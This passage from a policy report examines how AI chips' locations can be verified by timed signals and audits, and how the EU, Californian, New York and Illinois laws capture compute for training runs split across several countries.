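| Server | Round trip | Chip is within | What this settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 5 ms | 500 km | The chip is not in China | Whether it is in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia |
| Frankfurt | 5 ms | 500 km | The chip is in or near central Europe | Whether it is in Germany or one of several other countries |
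| Hanoi | 5 ms | 500 km | The chip is not in Beijing or Shanghai | Whether it is in Vietnam or southern China |
| Hanoi | 1 ms | 100 km | The chip is in Vietnam | Which building it is in |

Hainan, the nearest large part of China to Singapore, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so even a reply that took 15 milliseconds would show that a chip in Johor had not gone there. Hanoi is only about 130 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a reply would have to arrive in less than 1.3 milliseconds to rule out a move to China. That is possible if the server and the chip are in the same city and have a direct connection, but difficult otherwise.

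Using more servers narrows the area where a chip could be. Suppose two servers are 600 kilometres apart, and a chip's replies put it within 400 kilometres of one and 300 kilometres of the other. The chip must then be where the circles around the servers overlap, a lens-shaped area 100 kilometres wide and about 355 kilometres long, which a border could still run through.

The method is therefore better suited to enforcing export controls than to determining which government has authority over a chip. An export official mostly needs to know that the chip isn't in China, but a regulator trying to find out whether it is in Malaysia or Indonesia needs a closer server or an inspection. A timed signal also can't show who is using the chip or what it is computing. A missing reply proves very little, because the chip may have gone to China or may just be switched off.

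### Checking chips at scattered sites

The number of sites matters most for on-site audits. An inspector can audit a large data centre by checking a small random sample of its chips. If 5 per cent of the recorded chips are missing and the inspector asks to see 59 recorded chips chosen at random, the chance that all 59 are there is 0.95^59, or about 5 per cent. The inspector therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding that chips are missing. The sample needed is almost the same for a site with 10,000 chips as for one with a million. But if the million chips were spread evenly over 100 sites, the same assurance at every site would take 100 visits and 5,900 checks.

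Rehman points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which could mean visits on a fixed schedule that operators could prepare for. Surprise visits would be more convincing but would need more cooperation from the host country. American officials can't enter a data centre in Brazil without Brazil's consent, though a chip-maker could sell only to buyers who agree to visits by a private auditor.

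Certification is cheaper because the operator already knows which chips it has. But the 2025 draft accepted only American companies and their subsidiaries, so certification would cover fewer sites wherever localization rules replaced American operators with local ones.

Huizenga's amendment partly addresses this by also accepting attestations from any company the department considers reliable, which could include a Brazilian operator. But the condition about keeping secure control of the chips mentions only American companies, so it is unclear whether the Brazilian operator would have to meet the same standard, a different one or none. The department would also have less power over a local company that gave a false certificate, although it could deny that company more chips.

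Timed signals work best for tracking large numbers of chips. Once a landmark server is running in Frankfurt, checking another thousand chips within range costs little, even if they are in ten new buildings. CSET finds that signals are more cost-effective than inspections and scale better. The number of servers needed depends on how widely the sites are spread and how near they are to sensitive borders.

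However, someone has to install those servers and let the replies leave the data centre. A reply needs little more than the chip's identity and a signature, so privacy laws like the GDPR would rarely apply. Security rules are a bigger obstacle. A military site or a sovereign cloud may block all unapproved outgoing traffic, and Article 36 of China's Data Security Law would make an operator there wary of sending even device data to an American agency.

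A host government could run the landmark server itself, keep the detailed records and send Washington only a pass or fail for each chip. The bill might be meant to allow this sort of flexibility. But Washington would have to trust each host's server. CSET prefers a centralised system in which one body is responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. It recommends that a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security run the servers. A country that wants its data under national control may not accept that.

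CSET recommends combining signals with physical inspections. The signals would show which chips to worry about, and inspectors would visit only the sites holding those chips. With 100 scattered sites, this could reduce 100 routine visits to a handful, as long as the hosts let the inspectors in.

### Approved data centres

The United States already has a way to get a host country's consent before the chips arrive. In autumn 2024 the Commerce Department extended its "validated end user" programme to data centres, so approved sites can receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The operator must describe its customers and security, and agree to on-site reviews by American officials. The host government also gives the United States assurances about keeping the technology secure. A committee from several American departments decides whether to approve the site.

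The main advantage for compute-based oversight is that approval doesn't depend on an American operator. A Malaysian company could qualify if it accepted the conditions and its government gave the assurances. Localization would then reduce Washington's access less, because Washington would have negotiated that access with the host country instead of relying on an American company. The UAE has since received its own, broader arrangement.

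Extending the programme to many small sites would still be slow, because officials have to examine each applicant's security. An operator with 1,000 chips may not find the application worthwhile. A host government could also undermine its assurances later. If it passed a law against sharing customer records, the operator might be unable to keep its promises to the United States. The United States could then stop new shipments but would have trouble recovering the chips already there.

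### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, publicly opposed the bill, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, heard something different in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm the remark. Foster has an interest in presenting his bill as practical, so this is weak evidence by itself.

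Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, is better evidence. It lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres, and uses server data and communication delays to judge whether the chips are at authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States. These companies could use it to verify their chips' identity and location in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia also checks some customers' sites itself after shipment. The software is free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), so price shouldn't deter small operators.

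The tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips at the time of the announcement. Even if each chip had the computing power of two and a half H100s, together they would equal less than 2 per cent of the world's AI compute at the start of the year. The new requirement will raise that share, but Nvidia's announcement did not extend it to governments or to companies that buy chips for their own use.

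Fleet Intelligence is good evidence that chips can report useful information about their location. It is weaker evidence that tracking would work on customers who want to deceive the system, because most of the 100,000 chips presumably belong to companies that installed the software willingly. Nvidia also earns money from the sales it would be policing, the kind of conflict of interest that CSET's third party is meant to avoid.

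CSET's position falls between the industry's and Foster's. It expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial" cost, but thinks their shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends letting companies try different methods before the government decides whether to impose one. That seems sensible. The bill's first year would allow some of this, though a year is a short time to test a system against people trying to defeat it.

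### Foreign suspicion of tracking

Tracking can also give foreign governments a reason to avoid American chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia already had mature technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches. Beijing published no evidence that the H20 had either, but made clear that it regarded tracking as a security threat.

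China has continued to object. In July 2026 it denounced the plan to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

Huizenga's amendment partly addresses such fears because it doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would stop a chip working outside a set area) or physical changes to the hardware to verify location. A chip that only answers timed signals reveals roughly where it is, but the United States can't use the signal to turn it off. European or Indian officials might accept that more readily than a system that lets Washington interrupt their hospitals' computing.

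Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill in 2027. Under it, an advanced chip would need a licence to operate, and a system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. The licence requirement would make a diverted chip much less useful. But it could keep American cloud services out of level 2 of the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, because Washington might be able to disrupt them. European governments would then have a stronger reason to want non-American chips, which Washington would find harder to track.

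## Reporting training runs that span several countries

An inspector can confirm that four data centres still have their chips without learning that the chips are all training one model. The developer knows this because it planned the run, but each compute provider usually sees only its own share of the work.

Localization matters much less for reporting duties that fall on developers than for those that fall on compute providers. A developer's duty depends on the company or the market where it sells its model, so moving the chips to another country changes little. Under a provider's duty, such as the one the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, each provider reports only part of the total when a developer splits a run among several providers. The duties now in force in the EU and the American states fall on developers.

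### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could seriously affect public health, safety or society across the EU market. Under Article 52 of the Act, the developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that developers should estimate total training compute before the main training run begins, since they have to reserve the chips in advance anyway. The Commission can therefore learn about a run before it starts.

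The notification must give the amount of compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer estimated it, but it doesn't have to say where the training took place. Developers must also keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. This documentation covers the compute, the training time and the energy the model consumed, according to *AI Act Documents*, which reproduces the relevant annex. The energy figure could be a useful check on the compute figure, but a developer that doesn't know its energy use may estimate it from the compute, which would make the check circular.

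The reporting duty applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it trains the model, but does not cover models that never reach that market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that used a model only for its own research outside Europe might not have to report it.

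The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted this year, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but left this date unchanged, according to a law firm's briefing, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal talks with developers as its preferred first step, before any use of formal powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, about three weeks after enforcement began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

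The threshold is now low. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26. But a low threshold helps with runs split between countries, because a developer would have to leave out most of its computing to appear below it.

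### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must know its total to tell whether the law covers it, but does not have to report that total. The text in the AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish a new model's supported languages and intended uses, among other things, but not how much computing the training used or where it took place.

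California's law requires all developers above its compute threshold to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. By January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must start recommending updates to the law's definitions, and in doing so it must consider whether outsiders could verify which developers the law covers.

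New York's RAISE Act sets the same threshold and requires similar safety documents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. The law would cover a model trained entirely in Abu Dhabi if New Yorkers could use it.

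Large developers also have to file a disclosure statement with their names, their New York offices, their main owners and three contacts. The list doesn't include data centres, but the state's new AI office can write rules and require other information in the statement, so it could probably ask for compute totals and training sites without a new law. Registration opened in November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

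Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups it with the other two laws as a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 315 is therefore more likely to produce safety documents than a record of training runs.

| Law | Status | Compute figure | Training location |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Yes | No |
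| California SB 53 | In force | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Not unless the state asks | Not unless the state asks |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 2027 | Probably not | Probably not |
| US federal order of 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | Notice of runs above 10^26 | Only for very large clusters |

### The lost federal reports

President Biden's 2023 order, the only scheme in the table that required locations to be reported, is no longer in force. Under the order, clusters had to be reported only if they had fast links between the chips and a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second, which is about 101,000 H100s. A developer could have trained a model above the 10^26 threshold on a much smaller cluster, and the government would have known about the run but not necessarily about the site.

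*Beyond Training* lists no federal successor to the revoked order in its September 2026 comparison of training thresholds. Ansari thinks the order at least showed that a government can administer compute reporting. But nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a developer wanted to mislead officials.

### One training run, in one country and in four

Suppose a Californian developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days on H100 chips. The Commission's guidelines give a formula for the total:

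C = N × L × H × U.

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that speed the chips actually reach. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds. If the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak, then

N = 10^26 ÷ (7,776,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 32,500.

In one version of the example, the developer rents all 32,500 chips from one provider in Germany. In the other, it rents about 8,100 from each of four unrelated providers, one each in Germany, Norway, India and the United Arab Emirates, and links the sites. The table applies if the developer plans to sell the model in Europe and the United States.

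| Who | All the chips in Germany | A quarter of the chips in each country |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | The total, 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and how the developer estimated it | The same |
| California and New York | Safety documents | The same |
| US federal government | No routine report | No routine report |
| Germany | A data centre's owner and power, but not its customers | The same, for a smaller site |
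| Norway | Nothing | Basic details of one site and its workloads |
| India | Nothing | One customer's name, ownership and purpose, if officials ask |
| UAE | Nothing | Whatever the operator has to report under terms that are largely secret |
| Each provider | A run of at most 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP | A run of at most 6.25 × 10^25 FLOP |

Splitting the run across countries does not change what the Commission learns. At a steady pace, the model would pass 10^25 FLOP on the ninth day, and the developer would have known this before training began. Each host government, however, can see only a data centre drawing roughly 7 to 10 megawatts. That is large enough for the EU's energy register but otherwise unremarkable, and no host government has a reason to think its site is handling a quarter of a larger training run.

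The last row, the upper limit that each provider could work out from its billing records, shows how provider reporting can fail. With all the chips in one place, that limit is well above 10^26 FLOP, so a rule with that threshold would require a report, but when the same run is split among four providers, each limit falls below the threshold and no report is due. A provider that rents out fewer than about 13,000 H100s for 90 days can't by itself host a run of 10^26 FLOP. If one company ran all four sites, it could add up its own records. US export law already combines linked data centres in this way, but only to measure the computing they provide to companies from China and a few other places.

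The United States could still order the Californian developer to list its sites, because the developer is an American company. It would be much less likely to get such a list from a foreign developer that used no American provider.

### Training across linked sites

The four-country run is invented, but developers do train across several sites, as Li and colleagues documented for Meta's Llama 4. A single building or campus can run out of power or space before a developer has all the chips it wants, so the developer can link it to another site.

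Meta's case doesn't show that frontier developers train across borders, because sites tens of kilometres apart are usually in the same country. Localization laws give developers little reason to start. A more plausible reason is access to power, for instance if the nearest spare supply is in a neighbouring country.

Overseers could also try to detect training from signals such as a data centre's power use and network traffic. Ansari cites software that identified AI training this way with 95 per cent accuracy. But those tests used cooperative data centres, and accuracy falls when developers spread training over several providers. Training methods that need less communication between sites could weaken site-based detection further.

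### What joint reporting would need

Regulators would first need a way to tell that computing in different countries belongs to the same run. A customer code, of the kind that could help with know-your-customer checks, doesn't settle this. It might show that one company was using chips in Frankfurt and Mumbai, but the Mumbai chips could be answering users' questions. A shared identifier for the run itself could work like this:

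1. The developer notifies a regulator of the planned run and receives a code.
2. It gives the code to every provider that will supply chips.
3. Each provider reports the type of chip and the hours used under that code to its own government.
4. The governments send these figures to the regulator that issued the code.
5. That regulator adds them up and compares the result with the developer's total.

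In the example, the four providers' reports would add up to 2.5 × 10^26 operations at peak speed. The developer's total of 10^26 would imply that the chips ran at a plausible 40 per cent of their peak. If one provider failed to report, the figure would rise to 53 per cent. That is high, but it would not prove that a site was missing, because the Commission assumes 50 per cent in one of its own examples. The comparison would catch only large omissions unless providers reported the chips' utilization as well as their running time.

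A developer that wanted to hide a run wouldn't ask for a code, so providers would also have to report big jobs that came without one. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold. A warning at half of 10^26 would catch all four providers' shares in the example, if the providers counted chips as running at peak speed.

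#### Counting the same things

The regulators would also need common rules for counting compute, and the laws currently differ. The Commission's guidelines include the compute a developer uses to generate private training data, even data it later discards. California's definition covers the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes, but doesn't mention generating data beforehand.

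If a developer spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on the main run, 1 × 10^25 on fine-tuning and 2 × 10^25 on generating private data, its total under European rules is 1.1 × 10^26. Its total under California's rules may be only 9 × 10^25, which would put the model below the state's threshold.

The guidelines accept an estimate that the developer believes is within 30 per cent of the true figure. For a reported total of 10^26, that allows an error of 3 × 10^25 in either direction, more than any one of the four sites contributed. This margin is reasonable for the Commission's purpose, which is to decide whether a model passes a threshold, but it is too wide for checking whether a developer has declared every site.

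Better measurements could come from the chips themselves. Ansari notes that H100s already have counters that track operations, but engineers designed them to find faults rather than to resist a dishonest owner. He cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough to be useful.

#### A channel between regulators

Authorities have some channels for getting information about these runs, mostly within one jurisdiction. In the EU, the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and national authorities can ask the AI Office to request information for them. German officials could therefore ask whether the Frankfurt site's customer had notified the Commission of a large run, though they would need to know who the customer was.

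California can pass incident reports to the U.S. federal government and to state agencies. New York can send incident reports and risk summaries to "other governmental entities", and its law doesn't limit that phrase to American entities. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. But the states don't routinely collect compute totals, so for now they could exchange only safety information.

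A worldwide channel could take a long time to set up. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, note that the United States first proposed international control of nuclear material in 1946, about 11 years before the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute took effect. They also expect resistance from allies. France's AI Commission criticised the Biden order for reinforcing American dominance, and countries with young AI industries may be reluctant to join a scheme led by Washington.

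It would be easier for existing regulators to share records than to create an international agency. The European Commission receives compute totals for models that Californian companies train, and California receives incident reports about some of the same models. The two could exchange these records if their confidentiality rules allowed it. To trace a run across four countries, they would still need figures from the governments of the countries where the chips are located.
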